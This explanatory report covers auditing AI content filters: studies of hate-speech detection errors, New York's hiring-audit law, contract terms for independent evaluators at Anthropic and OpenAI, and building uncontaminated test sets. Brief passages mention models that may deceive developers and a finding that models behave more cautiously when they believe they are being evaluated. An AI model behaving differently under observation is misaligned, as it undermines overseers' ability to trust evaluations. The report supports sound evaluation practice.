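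The results for positive sentences are easier to interpret. According to *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences such as "All [slur] are great people." The other systems put more weight on the overall sentiment. A customer whose users reclaim slurs could therefore get very different results from two systems that both catch obvious hate.

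### Which results still apply

OpenAI released a newer moderation model, omni-moderation, after Hartmann and colleagues finished testing. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, compared the two models on hate speech written by language models and found omni-moderation slightly harder to fool with adversarial rewording. Their repeat of the original study still broadly confirmed the earlier weaknesses. They couldn't tell whether the model behind Perspective had changed.

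Other results concern products the homework company wouldn't be buying. Hartmann and colleagues tested Azure Content Moderator and Amazon Comprehend, which are separate from Azure AI Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are old models with several successors. Shukla and colleagues told Twitch about AutoMod's failures before publishing, so Twitch has had time to fix them. Before relying on any of these figures, a buyer should check that the vendor still sells the same product, then rerun a sample of the test.

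Different teams found that filters miss hateful text without slurs and flag harmless text that mentions certain groups. This general pattern is more durable than the individual numbers, but the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks because Hartmann's and Shukla's teams both used the SBIC and ToxiGen datasets.

None of the four studies caught a vendor lying. For Perspective, where they could compare the vendor's figure with their own, the figure held up on text like the vendor's. So the studies support the complaint about average customers much better than the complaint about self-interest. All four teams tested from the outside by sending texts and recording the answers, which a competent customer could also do. The studies therefore strongly support testing, but only moderately support paying someone else to do it.

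### Objections to outside audits

Hartmann and colleagues warn that fees for using commercial services make large audits too expensive for many researchers and civil society groups. These fees are a smaller problem for a single customer. At the $0.40 per 1,000 requests that Microsoft charged for its older service, checking 12,000 short messages would cost less than $5. At Perspective's limit of one request per second, it would take under three and a half hours. Most of the expense is people's time. If two teachers each spend 30 seconds labeling each message, they need 200 hours in total. The company has to pay for that work whoever runs the test, and an outside auditor also charges a fee.

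Several customers could share the cost of one audit, but the auditor would then have to choose texts that suit all of them, so the results would apply to an average customer rather than to any particular one. A shared audit works best for harms that look similar everywhere, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Vendors also object that openness helps people evade their filters and gives away trade secrets. This is a serious objection to publishing the exact phrases that get through, but a weak one to publishing error rates. Black-box tests reveal nothing that a paying customer couldn't discover. An auditor who needs to see inside the system can work as financial auditors do, reading confidential records and publishing only the conclusions. The homework company also has confidential material to protect, because its most realistic test data is children's messages. It has good reason to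 test in-house rather than hand those to another company, or at least to remove names and personal details first.

Auditor quality is a harder problem. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits for compliance and assurance as having "little to no agreed upon practices" or standards. It proposes borrowing from financial auditing, so that the auditor checks a system against criteria fixed in advance. That would make bad work easier to spot, but good criteria don't guarantee good labels or correct arithmetic. Even capable researchers make mistakes, as the odd figure for OpenAI suggests. A buyer should therefore ask any auditor for the counts behind its percentages and have someone at the company who can check them.

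An auditor's independence isn't guaranteed either. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have chosen. That is overstated, given the four studies above, but it fairly describes much paid work. The Federation wants a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Until that body exists, the customer has to secure the auditor's independence by contract.

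The best objection to an outside audit is that the customer's own test is more relevant. The homework company knows its thresholds, its students and what its teachers consider harmful, and it can rerun a test whenever the filter changes. An outsider using stock datasets would be testing something different, and Perspective's results show how much the answers can differ. If the company can test the filter competently, it should do so whether or not it also hires an auditor.

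But customers can also miss things or be biased. A company that has already launched its chatbot may not look hard for reasons to withdraw it. Its teachers can recognize bullying but may misjudge which messages come from a student at risk of suicide. Parents may reasonably give little weight to a company's good report on itself. An outside auditor can help with these problems by testing the company's own configuration on messages like those its students send. That costs more than a standard audit, but it mostly answers the objection about relevance.

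### New York's audits of hiring tools

An audit can also do harm if people trust it more than they should. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, supports outside assessment. But in its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen and two colleagues warn that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks and the harms that most affect people. It could even "do more to protect AI companies than people." In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen also warned of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence."

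CDT's example is New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion decisions to pay an independent auditor for a yearly "bias audit," publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. CDT writes that the law seems to have been "scoped too narrowly to meaningfully change employer behavior."

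The required test is narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that it covers only one kind of bias, disparate impact, and only by race and gender. The auditor compares how people of different races and genders fare when employers use the tool. A tool that picked applicants at random would do well on this test despite being useless for hiring, and so could one that treated disabled applicants terribly.

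Few employers seem to have taken part. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found only around 20 that had completed and published an audit. After interviewing 17 practitioners and experts, it concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. Tanigawa-Lau, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, since one is of employers and the other of documents, but 116 is still small for New York's job market. Some employers without a published audit may not be breaking the law, because whether it covers a particular tool depends heavily on the details.

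Publishing the audits didn't help applicants much either. Researchers from Cornell University, the institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied how useful the law was to job seekers. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, they concluded that applicants can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, weakly. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, summarize an audit by the state Comptroller, who found that the responsible city department handled complaints inconsistently, did little to look for violations and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In a note to clients, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper tells employers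 to expect stricter enforcement, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

This experience is a poor argument against outside audits in general, because New York required a narrow test, did little to enforce it, and relied on applicants to notice the results. A company that commissions an audit voluntarily can avoid these mistakes, since it can choose the harms that matter to it and has its own reasons to read the report. It should also decide beforehand what it will do with the results, because an audit that wouldn't change what it does isn't worth paying for. The homework company, for example, might decide to change vendors if the filter misses more than 15% of messages about self-harm.

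### Choosing a kind of check

The right check depends on how serious the filter's mistakes could be, how much the customer relies on the filter, and whether the customer can test it competently. Mistakes include false alarms, because blocking a frightened teenager's plea for help can be as serious as missing a threat. Another safeguard, such as the model's own refusals or a human reviewer, reduces reliance on the filter only if someone has tested that it works. To test the filter competently, the customer must be able to gather realistic examples, label them correctly and run enough of them through it.

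| Harm from a mistake | Reliance on the filter | Can the customer test it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo | Another tested safeguard exists | Yes or no | Read the documents and send a few trial messages |
| Minor and easy to undo | The filter is the only safeguard | Yes | Run a customer test |
| Minor and easy to undo | The filter is the only safeguard | No | Rely on the documents and any recent outside study of the same product |
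| Serious or irreversible | Another tested safeguard exists | Yes | Run a customer test and repeat it after changes |
| Serious or irreversible | Another tested safeguard exists | No | Commission a third-party audit |
| Serious or irreversible | The filter is the only safeguard | Yes | Run a customer test and commission a third-party audit |
| Serious or irreversible | The filter is the only safeguard | No | Commission a third-party audit and delay launch until it is done |

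The table has two exceptions. If a law requires an audit, the company has to get one. A third-party audit is also worth paying for, even when the company could do the test itself, if people who have no reason to trust the company must rely on the result, such as a school district deciding whether to let students use the chatbot.

The company should apply the table to each kind of harm separately. Swearing is a minor problem for a homework chatbot, so the documents and a few trial messages are enough if the model itself reliably avoids swearing. Hateful messages are more serious, but the teachers can label them, so a customer test is enough if the model's refusals have also passed one. For self-harm, the company should hire an outside auditor with clinical expertise and wait for the results before it launches, because a mistake could lead to a death, nobody has measured how well the model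 handles such messages without the filter, and the teachers aren't qualified to label them.

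## Agreeing on the auditor's independence, access and right to publish

The homework company has decided to hire an outside auditor with clinical expertise to test how its filter handles messages about self-harm. The vendor would like a good result, and so would the company, which wants to launch its chatbot. The contract therefore has to protect the auditor from pressure by both.

The most useful public examples of such terms come from audits that examine frontier models, the most advanced ones, for dangers such as deceiving their developers. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to do this work inside their offices. These evaluations don't measure how many self-harm messages OpenAI's moderation service misses, but the companies and the evaluators had to settle the same questions about money, scope and publication, and many of their answers would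 work for a filter audit.

### Who chooses the auditor, pays it and sets the scope

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting company Accenture fits that rule less well. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, which gives it another reason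 to stay on good terms with AI companies.

OpenAI chose four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

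Goodfire's position is more awkward. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still do excellent research, but anyone relying on it as an independent check would want to know this history.

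The homework company has to pay its auditor, since nobody else will, but it can agree to a fixed fee that it owes whatever the result. It can also require the auditor to disclose any shares in the vendor and any other business with the vendor or the company. An auditor who hopes to sell the company a repair afterward has a reason to find faults, so the contract should also bar such sales.

The party that sets the scope can shape the result. In METR's first assessment at OpenAI, OpenAI specified that METR would examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), but METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

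A similar division would suit the homework company. The company knows which harm worries it, so it can limit the audit to self-harm. The auditor should then choose the messages, label them and decide how to test. If the company chose the messages, it might leave out the slang that its filter misses, perhaps without realizing it.

### Who can edit or delay the report

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators' staff could carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the measures under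 discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes replies from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it said, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts. The sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, though by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

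Anthropic's reply concedes quite a lot. Anyone whose sign-off is required for a report can block its publication, and a new audit firm has the least power to object.

Anthropic announced METR's terms two days after the Reuters story. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

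OpenAI's assessors also control their own reports, with more exceptions. OpenAI can see Transluce's report before release and request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information." Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, has a slightly different deal. OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because it's unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

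Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objects to any such power. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety." That goes too far for a filter audit, since an auditor can publish the miss rate without the phrases that get past the filter. The danger is a vague definition of what counts as confidential. If a vendor has never published its filter's miss rate, the rate is "non-public information," and a clause like the one in Transluce's agreement could let the vendor ask the auditor to remove the main result.

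The right to tell readers about redactions is worth negotiating for, and METR's reports show that such disclosures can be brief. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an Anthropic report, lists the private evidence METR used, including five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

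The homework company could adapt these arrangements as follows. The numbers are suggestions.

| Question | Term for the filter audit |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company, after asking the vendor only about conflicts of interest |
| Who pays? | The company, a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| What other business is allowed? | No shares in the vendor; the auditor discloses all work for either party in the past three years and sells neither a repair |
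| Who sets the scope? | The company names the harms; the auditor chooses the messages and methods |
| Who can edit the report? | Both parties may correct facts within 10 working days; neither may change conclusions |
| What can they redact? | Personal data, trade secrets and phrases that evade the filter, but never error rates, settings or test dates |
| Who can delay it? | The vendor, by up to 30 days, to fix a serious flaw |
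| What if someone refuses access? | The report names the request and explains how the refusal limits the findings |

A vendor that isn't a party to the contract doesn't have to follow it. If the auditor needs confidential documents, the vendor will probably insist on its own agreement, and the auditor should read the publication clause before signing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers, so an auditor can reasonably ask other vendors for theirs.

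### What each level of access can test

The Anthropic and OpenAI evaluators need to work inside the companies because much of what they study, including unreleased models and training records, isn't available elsewhere. A filter auditor can do most of the work from outside.

| Access | Who can grant it | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The company | What students see from the whole chatbot, with the filter and the model's refusals combined |
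| Developer interface | The vendor, to any paying customer | The filter's detection and false-alarm rates at a given setting |
| Raw scores | The vendor, if its service returns them | How both rates change when the threshold moves |
| Configuration | The company | Whether the chatbot runs at the settings the auditor tested |
| Logs | The company | What the filter did with real messages, and how often it failed to run |
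| Weights | The vendor, or anyone who has downloaded a guard model | Whether a result holds on an identical copy, and how the filter withstands attacks designed with inside knowledge |
| Staff and documents | The vendor | How the vendor got its advertised figure, how many tests it ran, and whether it trained on the test examples |

The company already has, or can buy, the first five. Those are enough to test the claim that matters most to it, that the filter catches self-harm messages at the company's own settings. To establish where AWS's 88% came from, the auditor also needs the test records or someone who worked on the test.

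Talking to that person may help more than the records. Chiodo says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, because "they can't get anything done." OpenAI's terms restrict assessors' contact with its employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted these terms with chief executive Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access." If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.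 Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Working closely with a company's staff can compromise an evaluator's independence. Chiodo worries that evaluators who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticize people who have become almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture." A filter audit avoids most of this risk because the auditor might need only two interviews with the vendor's engineers and would not have to work in their office.

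### What black-box testing misses

Many AI safety researchers argue that black-box access is not enough for a serious audit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons to think that testing a finished model shortly before release is insufficient. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, before any outsider can test it. Many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also detect that it is being evaluated.

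The first reason hardly applies to a filter, which can't protect students until it is running. The second applies strongly, because the homework company needs to know more than whether the filter works well today. It also needs to know whether the vendor tests each update before releasing it, and the company can't learn that from any number of test messages.

The third may matter for guard models because they are language models. According to Krywko, Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought they were talking to an AI company's employees. This doesn't show that guard models do the same, but it is a good reason to keep the auditor's name and phrases like "test case 14" out of the messages.

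A black-box tester also sees only how the filter handles the inputs they thought to try. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to a message lower its score most, and so find weaknesses that might take far longer to find by guessing. A filter can also give the right answer for a bad reason. It might catch every test message about self-harm because each contains the word "suicide," then miss a message from a student who writes that her family would be better off without her.

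A careful black-box tester can often find that kind of fault, though. Shukla and colleagues found that Twitch's filter depended heavily on the presence of slurs, without seeing any of its code.

Black-box tests are also strong evidence of failure. If the filter misses 300 of 1,000 realistic self-harm messages, access to its weights might explain the misses but wouldn't change the result. A good result is weaker evidence, because it covers only messages like those in the test. For a company deciding whether to switch vendors, a measured miss rate on realistic messages is probably more useful than a visit to the vendor's offices.

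### Checking that students get the filter the auditor tested

An accurate audit is useless if it examined the wrong filter. The auditor might test a newer version, a version from a different region or an account that the vendor treats specially. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if an engineer who wants to help gives the auditor the latest release.

The easiest precaution is to record the version, region, thresholds, checkpoints and time of every test. Vendors can update a hosted filter without changing its version label, so the auditor should also ask the vendor for the dates of any updates during the audit and save the full response to every message.

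The auditor should also test from an ordinary account, ideally one with the same settings and price plan as the homework company's own. Vendors can easily recognize evaluators who use special accounts, and may keep what they send. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one AI developer said it would ask outside evaluators who test models before release whether it could keep records of their messages. Another offered not to retain such evaluators' data on request, if technically feasible. The company should get a written promise that the vendor won't train on the test messages, or the next audit will overstate how well the filter works.

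Repeated probes can reveal unannounced changes to the filter. Suppose the auditor sends the same 200 messages twice on Monday and two of the filter's decisions change through normal variation. If 15 decisions have changed by the following Monday, the vendor has probably updated something, and the auditor should find out what before combining the two weeks' results. The company can keep running the probes after the auditor leaves.

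### One question, two routes

The auditor also has to check that messages are moderated the same way whichever route they take to the model. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Dual Standards*, a study published by the internet-freedom workshop FOCI. During one week in October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to each model through its consumer website and again through its developer interface. Judges compared each pair of answers and decided which, if either, was more moderated. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 100, in which each route's answer was more moderated.

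| Judge | Gemini: website / developer interface | ChatGPT: website / developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive than the developer interfaces. All three rows of the table show this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The human judges found a difference in only 10 of the Gemini pairs, which split 6 to 4. If the website and developer interface were equally restrictive, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in four. Claude found far more differences, but it agreed with the humans on only 14% or so of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier, which scored each answer individually, gave the opposite result for Gemini. It marked 89% of the developer interface's answers as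 moderated, compared with 78% of the website's.

The study also collected only one answer per question from each route. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some of the differences between routes may be due to chance. Asking each question several times through the same route would have shown how much the answers vary by chance.

Answer length is better evidence that the routes differ somehow. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the developer interface, while Gemini's averaged 1,746 and 2,333. Differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. They don't show which route is safer, and because the study compared whole answers, it couldn't separate the effect of a filter from the model's own caution.

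An auditor can reach the homework company's filter through the students' app or through a direct connection, which is the route auditors normally use. The app might split long essays, drop earlier messages or call the filter with an old configuration. The auditor can send each of the same 200 messages five times by each route and compare the filter's recorded decisions. If the filter catches 90% of the harmful messages sent directly but only 70% of those sent through the app, the fault may lie in the company's own software rather than the vendor's filter.

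### Permission to test

Testing a filter means sending it harmful messages, which can look just like abuse and get the tester banned, as Shukla and colleagues found on Twitch. Terms of service may forbid customers to bypass safeguards, send automated messages or publish test results. A tester who breaks these terms risks losing the account and possibly being sued.

Some vendors invite some kinds of testing. OpenAI encourages security research by "hackers acting in good faith" and pays rewards for reports of security flaws. According to SecurityBrief, it has also created a separate public channel for reporting flaws in its models' behavior and ways people can misuse them. These programs suit someone who has found a striking failure, but they are a poor substitute for permission to send 12,000 messages and publish the miss rate, because an ordinary message that the filter misses may not count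 as a flaw.

Some researchers have proposed a "safe harbor," in which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow published rules. The rules might require testers to protect users' privacy and report serious flaws before publishing them. The main objection is that attackers could claim to be researchers. But companies could protect only testers who follow the rules, and terms of service are unlikely to deter attackers anyway.

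Until vendors offer this, the homework company should get written permission that covers the auditor's staff, the types of harmful content, the number of messages and the right to publish. It should also ask the vendor not to suspend the company's main account over the tests, since that could shut the chatbot down for every student. If the vendor knows which account will send the tests and when, it could treat that account differently. To avoid this, the company can negotiate a general right to test when it first buys the service, so that the auditor can start on any day without notice.

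## Building a labelled test set that the vendor has not seen

An auditor with permission to test the filter still needs messages to send and a correct label for each one. Researchers have published many labeled collections, called benchmarks, and running a filter on them costs very little. But a good score on a public benchmark can mislead a buyer, so the homework company's auditor needs its own test set.

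### Why public benchmarks mislead

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects contamination, meaning that the models' training data may have included the public prompts.

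The accuracy figures exaggerate some of the falls, because 38% of the public prompts are harmless but only 7% of the new ones are. A filter that never flagged anything would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. Detection rates avoid this problem. Young doesn't give them for each set, but we can estimate them to within a few percentage points from the published totals.

| Guard model | Accuracy: public / new | Detection rate: public / new |
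|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | about 90% / 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21–22% / 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | about 50% / 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard did far worse on the new prompts, but Llama Guard may not have done worse at all, even though its accuracy halved. Granite Guardian was consistently poor, catching about half the harmful prompts in both sets and getting a third of the harmless ones wrong. In 11.1% of cases it replied like a chatbot instead of giving a verdict. Young wants guard models to be judged primarily on how well they generalize to new prompts, but a filter that guessed at random would score very well by that standard, because its accuracy would not fall on new prompts.

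Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard's fall, but so could the style of the new prompts. Many of the public prompts ask for something harmful outright or use a well-known trick. The new prompts mostly hide the request in a plausible professional setting, and Young acknowledges a possible bias toward styles expected to succeed. One is a polite question from someone who claims to work for a supplier, and a filter could reasonably let it through. Young concedes that the results can't prove contamination. To test for it, an auditor would write new prompts that match the public ones in topic, style and difficulty. If the filter still did much better on the public prompts, contamination would be the likely reason.

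Someone with the training data could also search it for copies of the test items. *StepGuard* (2026) describes such a search, in which at least 99.7% of the test instructions scored below 0.90 for similarity to their closest match in the training data. Outsiders can't do this when the developer keeps the training data private, but for some models the overlap is publicly known. Hu (2026) points out in *Safety-Flag* that the guard models WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names.

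The rows of Young's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445, a difference of 100 harmless prompts. The published results fit the smaller total, so the percentages are probably sound.

A developer can also inflate a filter's score without any contamination. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial," which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calculates its average score using whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but a customer has to pick a mode without knowing which will do better.

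### Writing rules and matching them to the filter's categories

The company and the auditor should first write a policy in rules plain enough for a new teacher to apply. "Flag harmful content about self-harm" is too vague. Each rule should describe a kind of message and state whether the filter should flag it. The company might respond to a flag by showing the student a helpline or alerting a counselor instead of blocking the message. The rules below are invented, and the middle column uses Microsoft's four main categories.

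| Rule | Microsoft's category | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a student who talks about wanting to hurt themselves | Self-harm, possibly at low severity | Count a miss at the company's threshold, even if a lower one would have caught it |
| Flag a request for ways to hurt oneself | Self-harm | Count a miss against the vendor's claim too |
| Flag a student who describes neglect at home | No clear match | Record a miss as a gap in coverage |
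| Don't flag an essay about suicide in a novel | None, though the words may resemble self-harm | Count a flag as a false alarm |

The auditor should then report two detection rates: one for the harms the vendor says it covers, which is a fair test of the vendor, and one for the company's whole policy, which shows what its students are exposed to. The gap can be large. Hu found that Google's ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in six benchmarks.

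Differences between filters' categories can also make one filter look far stricter than another. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three filters on 258 counseling transcripts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, compared with 2% for OpenAI's filter and 1% for ShieldGemma. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were in its "Specialized Advice" category, which treats specialized financial, medical or legal advice as unsafe. Without that category, it would have flagged roughly 3%, much like the others.

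Kim and colleagues also compared the filters with human labels for toxic or inappropriate responses by therapists. OpenAI's filter caught 9%, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. Llama Guard's lead disappears when false alarms are counted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless items passed, was 51%, so it must also have flagged about a third of the harmless items, almost as often as harmful ones. The detection rates seem to rest on only about 35 harmful items. A therapist can also be dismissive without breaking any rule on OpenAI's list, so some of the misses may reflect a difference between the human labels and OpenAI's rules.

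Researchers tried giving one filter another's definitions, but the results were unreliable. Classifiers such as OpenAI's still used their own fixed categories. The auditor therefore has to match the categories by hand.

Guard models also disagree about ordinary web text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested three of them, along with four filters that developers use to clean training data, on more than 300,000 sentences from web pages. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 and 0.30 with them.

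Their categories help explain why. On sentences that none of the training-data filters had flagged, about two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, and three-quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity or how a sentence represented people. Nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's flags were for politically sensitive topics, which a history teacher would want students to discuss.

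Two annotators also reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. The share of false alarms among a guard model's flags in a chatbot may be different, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences for the systems' disagreement on them, and asked the annotators whether to remove text from a collection, not whether to block a message from a teenager.

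### Testing the filter alone or the whole system

The vendor's claim is usually about the filter, but students experience the filter and the model together. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the research company Goodfire, tested Microsoft's filter on 1,250 annotator-written prompts. With no filter, the models gave 46 harmful answers. At the medium threshold, the filter caught only 16 of these, a detection rate of 35%. Yet users would have seen harmful answers to just 2.4% of the prompts, because the models handled most of the harmful requests safely without it. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise the 2.4% even though its filter missed most of the harmful answers.

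The result also depends on where the filter acts.

| What the filter checks | Prompts that led to a harmful answer being shown | Prompts that led to a useful, harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.68% | 94.00% |
| The user's prompt | 1.28% | 47.84% |
| The model's answer | 2.40% | 85.68% |
| Both | 0.96% | 45.84% |

Checking prompts appears to greatly reduce usefulness in this test, partly because a tactful refusal by the model counts as useful and a block doesn't. This scoring makes sense for self-harm messages, where a supportive reply may help a student more than a canned one. But annotators deliberately wrote many harmful prompts for the test, so the percentages don't describe ordinary traffic. When the researchers replayed 150,454 real inputs, the system blocked 0.15% with both the prompt and answer checks, and 0.11% with the answer check alone.

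The filter has to stop many more harmful prompts when the model behind it is weaker. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for a judgment the customer specifies, in front of a small language model. Alone, the language model answered 527 of 720 prompts labeled harmful. With Jev checking the prompts first, it answered 17, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250.

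Of those 17 answers, 15 were to the 200 harmful prompts in the XSTest benchmark and only 2 were to the 520 in AdvBench. An auditor who used AdvBench alone would have reported that 0.4% of harmful prompts got through, whereas 7.5% did on XSTest.

An answer to a harmful prompt isn't always harmful. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and judged 6 safe. A whole-system test therefore needs a label for each answer as well as each prompt.

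The homework company needs both tests for self-harm because nobody has measured how well its model handles such messages without the filter. The auditor can run both tests on the same messages. For each message, the auditor should save the filter's scores, the model's unfiltered answer, the filter's scores for that answer, and what the student would finally see. Cognetti and Krishnamachari saved answers and scores, so they could work out the effect of other thresholds without running the models again. If the company later changes its model, it can keep the filter's results on students' messages but must repeat the whole-system test.

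Testing the answer filter properly takes extra work because harmful answers are rare. In the Microsoft study, 1,250 prompts produced only 46 harmful answers. Clinicians can write more examples of dangerous answers, but the auditor should report the filter's results on those examples separately from its results on the model's real answers.

### Collecting the messages

The test messages should resemble what students write, including misspellings, slang and half-finished thoughts. If the filter receives earlier messages in a conversation, the auditor should include those too.

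Real conversations are the best source if the company has permission to use them and removes personal details. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes tests based on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use. The tests excluded temporary chats and business accounts, so the results best represent the remaining traffic. A similar gap could matter for the homework company if the students with the most to hide opt out.

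Before launch, the company won't have its own conversations. A supervised pilot can supply harmless messages, and clinicians can write messages about self-harm based on how teenagers talk to them. After launch, harmful messages will still be hard to find. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about ten harmful ones of all kinds, and fewer about self-harm.

Teachers' reports and a second, unrelated filter are better sources of harmful messages than the tested filter's own flags. Using those flags is easy, but it ruins the test because the filter has already caught all of those messages, so its detection rate would come out near 100%.

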